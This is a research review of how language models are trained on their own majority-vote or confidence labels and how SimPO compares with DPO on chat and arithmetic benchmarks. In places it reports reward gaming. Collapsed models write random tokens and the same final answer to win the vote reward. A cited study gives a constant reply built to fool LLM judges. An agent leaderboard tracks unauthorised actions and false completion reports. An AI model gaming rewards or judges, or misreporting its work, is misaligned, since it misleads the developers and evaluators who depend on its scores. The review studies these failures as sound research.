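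The best measure of agreement was a separate judge model, Prometheus 2 7B, which graded each answer using the other answers as references. It raised the win rate by 3.6 points, twice the gain from the same judge without references. Wu and colleagues then used these grades to build pairs for DPO, which improved Llama 2 13B by 7.1 points. Because the judge is a separate model, the strongest results from agreement on general instructions still depend on labels from outside the policy.

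## How self-generated labels go wrong and how to notice

Majority voting fails when a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, and drawing more samples makes the failure more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, one wrong answer 50% of the time and scattered other answers the remaining 10%. With eight samples, the wrong answer wins the vote 54% of the time, the right answer wins 30% of the time, and otherwise they tie. The wrong answer wins 78% of the time with 64 samples and 95% with 256.

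Training then strengthens the error. Suppose the developer gives the voted answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0, and the policy reaches the optimum from the first section with β = 1. One round of training raises the wrong answer's probability from 50% to 73% and lowers the right answer's from 40% to 22%. After a second round, the probabilities are 88% and 10%. The rising vote share looks like progress to a developer who doesn't know the right answer.

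ScPO does this damage less directly, because it rejects the least common answer. If the votes split 4, 3, 1, with the wrong answer first and the right one second, ScPO rejects a solution with the stray third answer and doesn't use the right answer. But the stray answers have only 10% of the probability between them, so if the wrong answer gains more than that, the rest has to come from the right answer. In 43% of samples of eight, no stray answer appears, and if the wrong answer wins such a vote without being unanimous, ScPO rejects the right answer.

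### When voting helps

Voting helps if the most frequent answer is correct on enough problems, even if it gets less than half the votes.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case of two possible answers. Let α be the share of problems on which the model prefers the wrong answer, and m the number of samples. If the right answer's probability is at least γ away from one half on every problem, then

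share of wrong labels ≤ α + e^(−2mγ²)

The last term accounts for unlucky samples. It is below 0.02 with γ = 0.1 and m = 200 samples, and it shrinks as m grows. More samples do not reduce α, and a developer cannot tell which problems contribute to α without outside information.

The number of problems needed depends on whether the errors have something in common. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, computed the update that Qwen3-1.7B-Base would get from rewards based on known answers, then recomputed it after changing some of the rewards for the same responses. They compared the directions of the two updates by cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Flipping 30% of the rewards at random weakened the update but left its expected direction unchanged. When they chose which rewards to flip by response length, the cosine fell to 0.29 with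 20% flipped and to −0.13 with 31% flipped.

Majority voting gave 7.5% of the responses a wrong reward, and its cosine was 0.997. Its errors were specific to individual problems, so they largely cancelled across a batch. If a model mishandled negative numbers in every problem, its errors would add up instead.

### Majority vote as a reward

Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning rather than preference pairs. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several solutions to a problem and raises the probability of those whose reward is above the group's average.

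*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority vote as the reward. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and those that match the most common answer earn a reward of 1. It trains on the test problems without their answers. Training ran for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, which has 30 competition problems, and for 10 on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

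| Model and test | Before (%) | After TTRL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 48.6 | 63.7 |

Part of the gain probably comes from tidier output. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Before training, its answers were longer on the easiest problems than on the hardest, which suggests that they often ran on until they hit the 3,072-token limit. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

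Zuo and colleagues also explain how TTRL can work when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the voted answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of individual rewards were correct. If the voted answer is wrong, a different wrong answer still correctly earns 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

However, reward accuracy makes self-generated labels look better than they are. Suppose eight of 64 solutions share the wrong answer that wins the vote, three are right and the other 53 are scattered errors. All eight rewarded solutions are wrong, but reward accuracy is still 83% because the 53 scattered errors correctly receive zero.

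### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), replaces the outside reward in GRPO with self-certainty, which is high when the model strongly favours a few tokens at each step. Entropy minimisation, a closely related approach, rewards the model for less spread-out next-token probabilities. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced the entropy method RENT, reports gains across several model families. The largest were in Qwen2.5-Math models that had scored near zero because they did not follow the instructions.

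In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. They trained on the 7,500 MATH training problems, 128 per step. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, a third of a pass through the data, and then fell, in some runs below its starting level.

Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to MATH-500 shows where the early gain came from.

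| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

After 20 steps the model put 28 more right answers in the required format but found no more right answers in total. By step 40 it found 30 fewer. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, which according to their own breakdown is the number of wrong answers.)

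Instruction-tuned models, which already follow the format, gained little. Zhang and colleagues tested whether initial entropy explains this by blending the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends that started with an entropy of about 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved.

### How long the gains last

Labels from majority voting stay useful for longer than labels from confidence, but they also fail eventually. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems, with 16 problems per step. At first, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did with known answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the level that training with known answers reached in the end,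 and then collapsed.

The collapse coincided with a jump in the majority-vote reward and in the KL divergence from the starting model. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. That behaviour receives the highest possible reward because all the samples give the same answer.

The experiments used different batch sizes, so the number of passes through the data is a better guide to duration than the number of steps.

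| Signal | Training problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty or entropy | MATH, 7,500 | Decline after about a third of a pass |
| Majority vote | DAPO, 17,398 | Peak after 0.4 to 0.6 of a pass, then collapse |
| Majority vote | MATH, 12,000 | Collapse after more than two passes |

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested whether better settings could prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples across five methods that reward a model from its own outputs. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and even the most stable ones collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes.

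Training on a small set of problems can avoid this collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on an answer to each one and accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they receive the same reward and the update is zero. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the difference between small and large sets to the parameters that problems share. With many problems, a small push towards one answer on some of them can spread to the rest. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. Collapse also grew with the number of training problems and with the starting model's entropy. TTRL's results from many passes over a small test set are therefore poor evidence that training on a large collection will stay stable.

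### Gains from meaningless rewards

A rise in accuracy does not prove that the model learned anything from the labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward for | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
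| Matching a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (1 or 0 at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They show that clipping can favour behaviour the model already tends to produce, even when rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes Python-like code without running it. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. At those rates, using code in every answer would raise accuracy by 11.5 points to 60.9%, so the switch to code can account for only about half of the 21.4-point gain.

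*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains from spurious rewards to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.8%. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. The autumn 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

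The effect depends strongly on the model. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed on the Llama and OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tried. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards worked for Llama on only two kinds of logic task. But random rewards can also work on models other than Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on the same responses with the same random rewards. Averaged over 16 runs, the two checkpoints gained 4.5 and 0.6 points with one set of responses, and 13.7 and 2.9 with another.

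Majority voting depends less on Qwen than random rewards do. When Shao and colleagues retested TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen but often gave other families no gain. However, Wang and colleagues saw TTRL raise Llama 3.2 3B Instruct from 40.3% to 57.4% on MATH-500, and Zuo and colleagues had similar success with it. These results make it unlikely that majority voting is merely equivalent to a random reward. A result on Qwen2.5-Math alone is still weak evidence unless the experiment includes a random-reward run for comparison.

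### Does the model learn anything new?

One view is that training on a model's own answers only makes it do more often what it could already do. The other is that the model learns something from one problem that helps it solve another.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) argue for the first view in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which follows individual problems through TTRL. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of the problems were solvable throughout. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, while the models got worse at 21.6%. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct did worst, degrading on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems and learning 0.2%, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B.

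The ratio of degraded to learned problems exaggerates the harm. Lin and colleagues describe degraded problems as having gone from correct to incorrect. If that were true of 53.8% of the problems, Llama's final accuracy could be at most 46.2%, but they report 52.1%, up from 43.9%. Unless the two figures come from different points in training, Llama must still solve many of the degraded problems, but less reliably. A problem counts as "learned", however, only if the model goes from being unable to solve it to solving it reliably.

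Tests that allow many attempts also support the first view. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) found that TTRL lowered pass@k for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024 from 35.5% to 14.9%, although it generally improved accuracy on single attempts. The trained model had stopped producing solutions that the starting model occasionally found.

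The best evidence for the second view comes from problems outside the training set. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes for 20 steps, with 256 problems per step. Of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After training, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the correct majorities became wrong. Votes on the training problems contain no information about the answers to other problems, so what the model learned must have transferred. Zuo and colleagues' models also ended up more accurate with a single answer than the starting model was with a majority vote. Making the old majority answers more frequent could not have produced that improvement.

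Wilson and colleagues' results on all of MATH-500 allow a rough division between the two effects.

| Gain after 20 steps | Trained on votes (points) | Trained on known answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Majority vote over 64 answers | 2.6 | 9.9 |

If training only made a model repeat its existing majority answers more often, its single answers would improve but the vote would stay the same. By this measure, most of the gain from voted labels comes from giving the same majority answers more consistently, and a small part comes from better majority answers. Training on known answers improved the vote almost four times as much as training on voted labels. These figures come from short training runs on a single model, so the proportions may differ for longer runs or other models.

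### What carries over to preference pairs

The problem of wrong majorities carries over in full because the errors are in the labels. Lucky hits offer less protection, since the chosen solution in a pair is always wrong when the voted answer is wrong. In ScPO, the SFT term also directly raises the probability of that wrong solution.

The clipping explanation does not apply to DPO, because DPO has no clipping and the effects of random labels cancel on average at the start of a round. Better formatting can still produce gains, because a solution without a readable final answer cannot win a vote. A developer can check for this by training a second model on finished solutions chosen without regard to the vote.

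The risk of collapse partly applies to ScPO. TTRL updates its labels at every step, whereas ScPO labels its data once per round and runs two or three rounds, so errors in ScPO have far fewer chances to reinforce themselves. This may be why ScPO's third round brought almost no gain but no collapse. However, when all samples agree, GRPO makes no update, while ScPO samples at a higher temperature until it finds a solution to reject. ScPO can therefore keep training on a wrong answer even after every sample at the usual temperature agrees on it.

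Training on preference pairs can still collapse if the labels change often. Wang and colleagues trained five small models on six benchmarks with PC-Dr.DPO, an online form of DPO that samples 32 solutions per problem and makes new pairs at every step. Its reference model is the policy from the previous step, so it changes with the policy and cannot keep it close to the initial model. The table gives the number of collapsed runs out of 30 for PC-Dr.DPO and for each of three reinforcement learning methods.

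| Method | Signal | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RENT | Low entropy | 11 |
| TTRL | Majority vote | 3 |
| Co-Reward | Agreement between versions of a question | 3 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | Voted answers, weighted by the DPO score | 2 |

Both DPO collapses were on AIME 2025, with models that started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. When correct answers are that rare, they almost never win a vote. Wang and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 cases, but this count includes the two in which every method collapsed.

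### Checks

Before training, a developer can use a few hundred problems with known answers to measure how often the majority answer is right at each vote share. If large majorities are often wrong, no vote threshold will fix the labels. During training, the developer can test the model on the same problems to check whether it is still improving.

| Measurement | Known answers needed | Warning sign |
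|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of single answers | Yes | Falls by more than sampling error |
| Vote share minus accuracy | Yes | Gap widens |
| Accuracy of a vote over many samples, and pass@k | Yes | Falls, even if single answers improve |
| Number of different answers per problem | No | Falls steadily |
| Final answers to unrelated problems | No | The same answer recurs |
| Share of problems whose voted answer changes | No | Drops early, on hard problems |

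The gap between vote share and accuracy can widen well before a collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' run with voted labels, the difference between the average majority-vote reward and accuracy grew from 0.09 to 0.15. When the labels were known answers, the difference stayed at 0.09 to 0.10.

The measurements that need no known answers are easier to make but ambiguous, because a model gives fewer different answers to a problem both when it learns to solve it and when it settles on a mistake. Comparing the run with one trained on known answers helps. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the number of different answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell steadily under majority voting but stayed much higher with known answers. Lin and colleagues found that the share of problems whose voted answer changes, which they call the flip rate, dropped before accuracy visibly fell. It also drops when the model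 settles on right answers, so a drop is a better reason to check accuracy than to stop training.

A fair test of the final result also needs a strong baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. If it does not, training may only have taught it the answer format.

### Remedies

**Stopping early** is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers. Accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same training step as on the other tests, so the best checkpoint on the small set was close to the best overall. The equivalent for ScPO is to compare the models from each round on such a set and keep the best.

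**Filtering by difficulty** allows longer training. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the third of DAPO problems where the starting model's vote was most decisive. Training stayed stable for three passes, or roughly 1,090 steps, and reached about the same accuracy as training on the full set with known answers. But the filter removes the hard problems, where the model has most to learn.

Vote share alone can also let contested problems through. With votes of 4, 3 and 1, the leading answer has half the votes, but one changed vote could produce a tie. ScPO's weight does not depend on the runner-up, so the pair drawn from these votes still gets 0.375. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes DiagEvo, which also filters by the ratio between the two most common answers.

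**Labels frozen from an earlier model** break the feedback loop because the policy can no longer change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues labelled DAPO once with the starting model and found that training was much more stable and performed about as well as with updated labels. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that frozen labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced far less of the update that known answers would give. The findings are compatible because the first concerns accuracy over a long run and the second concerns the quality of individual updates. Relabelling once per round, as ScPO does, is a reasonable compromise.

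**Protecting uncertain problems** is more complicated. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the voted answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to other answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems that were once contested but now look settled. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 29.2% accuracy on four benchmarks with TTRL-Guard, compared with 24.1% with TTRL. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.7% with TTRL-Guard and 57.6% with TTRL.

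None of these remedies can correct a wrong majority, because that takes information from outside the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. Known answers for some of the problems do this more reliably. Shafayat and colleagues left combining known answers with self-generated labels for future work, but the semi-supervised version of ScPO had already shown that the two work together. A developer with a limited budget for known answers should first set aside enough for the checks. The rest are most useful on problems where the vote is close, because the right answer is often among the samples and a known answer can identify it.

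## SimPO against DPO in its authors' own tests

SimPO owes its reputation to the experiments in the paper that introduced it, which Meng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024. They reported that SimPO beat DPO on chat benchmarks, by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Within each setup, they trained models with both losses on the same preference pairs, so the experiments compare the losses alone. With the stronger models, most of SimPO's lead on the chat benchmarks came from the correction for answer length. Both methods often made the models worse at arithmetic.

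### Setups, tuning and judges

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B from two starting points each. For the base setups, they fine-tuned the base model on UltraChat, a public collection of conversations, and then on the existing preference pairs in UltraFeedback. For the Instruct setups, they started with the chat models that Mistral and Meta had released, which were stronger but whose training is not public. They trained each chat model on pairs of its own answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, scored by the reward model PairRM.

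Meng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each method, trying up to 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO. They report the best result for each method and do not describe a separate validation set for choosing it. This favours SimPO, because they tried more combinations for it. If all settings were equally good, luck alone would put the best of 48 results about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 12 about 1.6. On AlpacaEval 2, that difference would be less than one point.

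For the Llama 3 base model, however, Meng and colleagues chose the sampling temperature that suited DPO best and used it for every method, which favoured DPO.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both main benchmarks, and the baseline model on Arena-Hard was an older version of GPT-4. A third benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, and the judge grades each answer from 1 to 10.

### Results on the chat benchmarks

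The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, in per cent.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard, before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
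| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO led in all eight comparisons, and most of the leads are too large to be sampling error. Each AlpacaEval 2 win rate has a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of 1.6 to 2.0. SimPO's lead is about four standard errors for the Mistral base model and 2.2 to 2.8 for the other three models. On Arena-Hard, the 95% intervals for DPO and SimPO overlap only for Llama 3 8B Instruct. DPO's interval there is 30.3 to 34.8 and SimPO's is 32.0 to 35.9, so SimPO's 1.2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

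These errors account only for the limited number of test prompts. Training again with a different random seed might also change the score, and Meng and colleagues report no such repeats.

The SimPO paper also tested seven other losses. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat its best rival in each setup by 3.6 to 4.8 points. Of the seven, only R-DPO, the variant with a length penalty, did better than plain DPO on this measure, so a well-tuned DPO was a strong baseline. Some weaker rivals' scores are uncertain because the paper's main table and appendix disagree. For instance, CPO's Arena-Hard score for the Llama 3 base model is 5.8% in one and 11.6% in the other.

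DPO and SimPO scored almost the same on MT-Bench. They tied in all four setups with GPT-4 as the judge, and differed by at most 0.3 with GPT-4 Turbo. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's small number of questions and to its grading answers one at a time. That seems right, since GPT-4 gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 8.1 before training and 8.0 after either method, even though the model's win rates on the other two benchmarks had risen by at least ten points.

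### What a better scorer did

In July 2024, Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than PairRM, to relabel the answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained again.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO, PairRM labels | DPO, ArmoRM labels | SimPO, PairRM labels | SimPO, ArmoRM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 40.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 37.9 | 47.5 | 40.5 | 47.5 |
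| Arena-Hard (%) | 32.6 | 35.2 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

Better labels raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO with the old labels raised it by 4.4. DPO with the new labels also beat SimPO with the old ones on every measure in the table, so a developer with a weak scorer would probably gain more from replacing it than from changing the loss. SimPO's gain of 9.0 points with the new labels is harder to interpret, because Meng and colleagues also raised its β from 2.5 to 10 and its γ from 1.4 to 3.

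With the new labels, SimPO and DPO had equal raw win rates, and SimPO's remaining advantage on AlpacaEval 2 came from shorter answers. IPO, an older DPO variant, matched SimPO's 36.6% on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less when the starting model is strong and the preference data is good.

### Gemma 2 and the votes of real users

The best-known SimPO model started from Google's Gemma 2 9B Instruct, again with ArmoRM as the scorer. Training took about 100 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, according to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*. The card also gives the DPO version's raw win rate and answer length, which the paper omits.

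| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Average length, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1 | 38.1 | 1,571 | 40.8 |
| DPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 2,016 | 58.9 |
| SimPO | 72.4 | 65.9 | 1,833 | 59.1 |

Both methods improved the model greatly, but SimPO led DPO by 4.6 points with the length correction, 0.5 without it, and 0.2 on Arena-Hard. The two other SimPO runs, at different learning rates, both scored 58.3% on Arena-Hard, slightly below DPO. SimPO's advantage for this model was therefore getting about the same raw results with answers 9% shorter.

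Meng and colleagues then entered the SimPO model in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. By 16 September 2024 it ranked 25th, and first among models with fewer than ten billion parameters, while the original Gemma model ranked 36th. The rankings show that people, like GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the trained model. But the team entered only the SimPO version, so the result is not evidence that SimPO is better than DPO. A DPO model with nearly the same raw win rate might have ranked as high.

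### Losses in arithmetic

Meng and colleagues also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, hardly changed. SimPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, by 2 to 14 points. Scores fell on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems. The comparison includes ORPO because its loss has a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term.

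| GSM8K accuracy (%) | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B base, after SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 8B base, after SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct lost more than a quarter of its accuracy with either method. SimPO did clearly worse than DPO for the Llama 3 base model (by 7 points) and for Mistral 7B Instruct (by 5 points). The other two differences are within sampling error. Gemma 2 lost no accuracy with either method and scored 88.5% after DPO.

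An average over several tests can hide a loss on one of them. Training Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO on the ArmoRM labels raised its average over the six tests from 66.9% to 67.7% but lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points.

### Why arithmetic suffered

Meng and colleagues offer several possible causes without settling on one. The first is the training data, since UltraFeedback mainly concerns helpfulness. Better labels reduced the drop in accuracy a little. With ArmoRM in place of PairRM, GSM8K accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.5% for DPO and from 50.7% to 55.7% for SimPO. Preference training can also improve arithmetic if the pairs are about arithmetic. In the IRPO experiments, plain DPO on correct and incorrect solutions raised the GSM8K score of Llama 2 70B Chat by six points.

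The training settings are the explanation with the strongest evidence. In the later learning-rate sweep, halving SimPO's learning rate removed nearly all of the accuracy loss for Llama 3 8B Instruct. A third explanation, that the tests formatted their prompts differently from the training data, is unlikely given the same sweep. The sweep used a different test procedure, without worked examples in the prompt, and the same SimPO model lost even more accuracy, falling from 78.5% to 57.4%.

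The last explanation is likelihood displacement, which is more likely when the two answers in a pair are very similar. Two solutions to a sum may differ in a single token, such as the 4 or 5 after "2 + 2 =". An SFT term counteracts the displacement. In the Llama 3 8B Instruct setup with PairRM labels, models trained with the four losses that include an SFT term (RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO) scored between 64.6% and 67.4% on GSM8K, while those trained with the five losses without one scored between 43.9% and 58.2%.

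However, the four losses with an SFT term improved the model's chat much less. Their length-controlled win rates were 27% to 31%, up from 26%, while the other five reached 33% to 45%. These four may have preserved arithmetic partly by changing the model less. ORPO's result on the Mistral base model suggests that the term can do more than limit change. There, ORPO nearly matched DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (14.7% against 15.1%) and raised GSM8K accuracy by 14 points. But the term doesn't always preserve arithmetic. RRHF also has an SFT term, and its GSM8K score fell from 28.1% to 4.8% in the same setup.

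Meng and colleagues tested the term directly by adding it to SimPO, using Llama 3 8B Instruct and the ArmoRM labels.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 68.7 |
| SimPO | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| SimPO with an SFT term | 41.4 | 64.1 |

Adding the SFT term recovered about two-thirds of the lost arithmetic accuracy but erased almost half of the chat gain. A lower learning rate looks like the better remedy. At 5e-7, SimPO without the term reached 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.5 points on GSM8K, compared with 4.6 points with the term. This comparison is rough because the two GSM8K procedures differ. A smaller weight on the SFT term might also have given a better balance.

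### How far to trust the judges

A high win rate means that the judge preferred the answers, but they may not be good. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a program that gave the same useless reply, designed to confuse the judge, to every question. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The best verified result of a real model on AlpacaEval 2 at the time was 57.5%.

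This finding concerns deliberate cheating, and nothing suggests that SimPO's models did anything similar. Constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The length correction is relevant to SimPO, though, because it favours short replies whether or not they are useful. It added almost ten points to the cheating reply's raw win rate of 76.9% because the reply was short.

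Even when models don't game the benchmarks, the benchmarks may not rank them as people would. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared the benchmarks' rankings of 23 models with the models' style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|
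| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.746 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.761 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 |
| IFEval | 0.919 |

IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to check whether answers obey instructions about things such as format. It matched the human ranking at least as well as the benchmarks with judges did, and the length correction on AlpacaEval 2 did not improve the match. These results weaken the case for SimPO over DPO with strong models, because SimPO's clearest lead there was on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and the two were nearly level on Arena-Hard. However, the correlations come from models of very different quality and may not apply to two versions of one model.

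Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Liu and colleagues measured a length-controlled win rate of 20.0% for Llama 3 8B Instruct before any further training, while Meng and colleagues measured 26.0%. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the figures are 44.9% and 51.1%. Differences in how the models generated their answers may explain the gaps. These gaps of about six points are as large as SimPO's biggest lead over DPO, so only comparisons within one paper are safe. The two papers' Arena-Hard scores for these models agree to within about a point.

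Judges are also inconsistent. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair of answers in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted on 58% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51% of those from Arena-Hard. Average scores are much steadier than single verdicts. When Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same answers to 500 prompts again with identical instructions, the overall score moved by about one point, although the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. SimPO's larger leads are well beyond such variation, but its 1.2-point lead on Arena-Hard for Llama 3 8B Instruct is about the same size. Inconsistency is a greater concern for a developer who uses a judge to label preference pairs, because training then relies on the individual verdicts rather than their average.

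Repeating the test does not remove a judge's consistent bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges can strongly favour a particular style of formatting. Meng and colleagues illustrate SimPO's quality with an answer from the SimPO-trained Mistral base model that groups its points under headings, while the DPO model's answer is a flat list. The headings may well help readers, but part of SimPO's lead could come from the judge's bias towards such formatting.

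### What has replaced these benchmarks

Arena-Hard now has a second version, with new prompts and a stronger baseline model, o3-mini. According to Yorke, its official configuration uses Gemini 2.5 as the judge and adjusts the scores for style.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still ranks text models by human votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes corrections for two biases in the votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In June 2026 Arena added an agent leaderboard, which uses votes as well as signs such as retries, file downloads and users' disapproval. An index introduced in October measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

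Research on preference losses has changed less. Im and colleagues, for example, still used length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in 2026 to compare DPO with SimPO. The benchmark remains convenient for small models and allows comparison with the 2024 results, but its old weaknesses also affect the new papers.

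## SimPO against DPO in independent comparisons

Independent researchers have mostly found that SimPO performs about as well as DPO once they tune both. The differences on chat benchmarks are usually within sampling error, though DPO has had a small lead on mathematics.

### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They tested eight losses using the same two stages, SFT on the UltraChat conversations followed by preference training on UltraFeedback. ORPO and ASFT normally combine the two stages, so the team moved the SFT term into a separate stage and added a β to both losses to scale the score.

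Running SFT as a separate stage before preference training mattered more than the choice of loss. In a preliminary test with Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.8% in its original one-stage form and 24.1% after separate SFT, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

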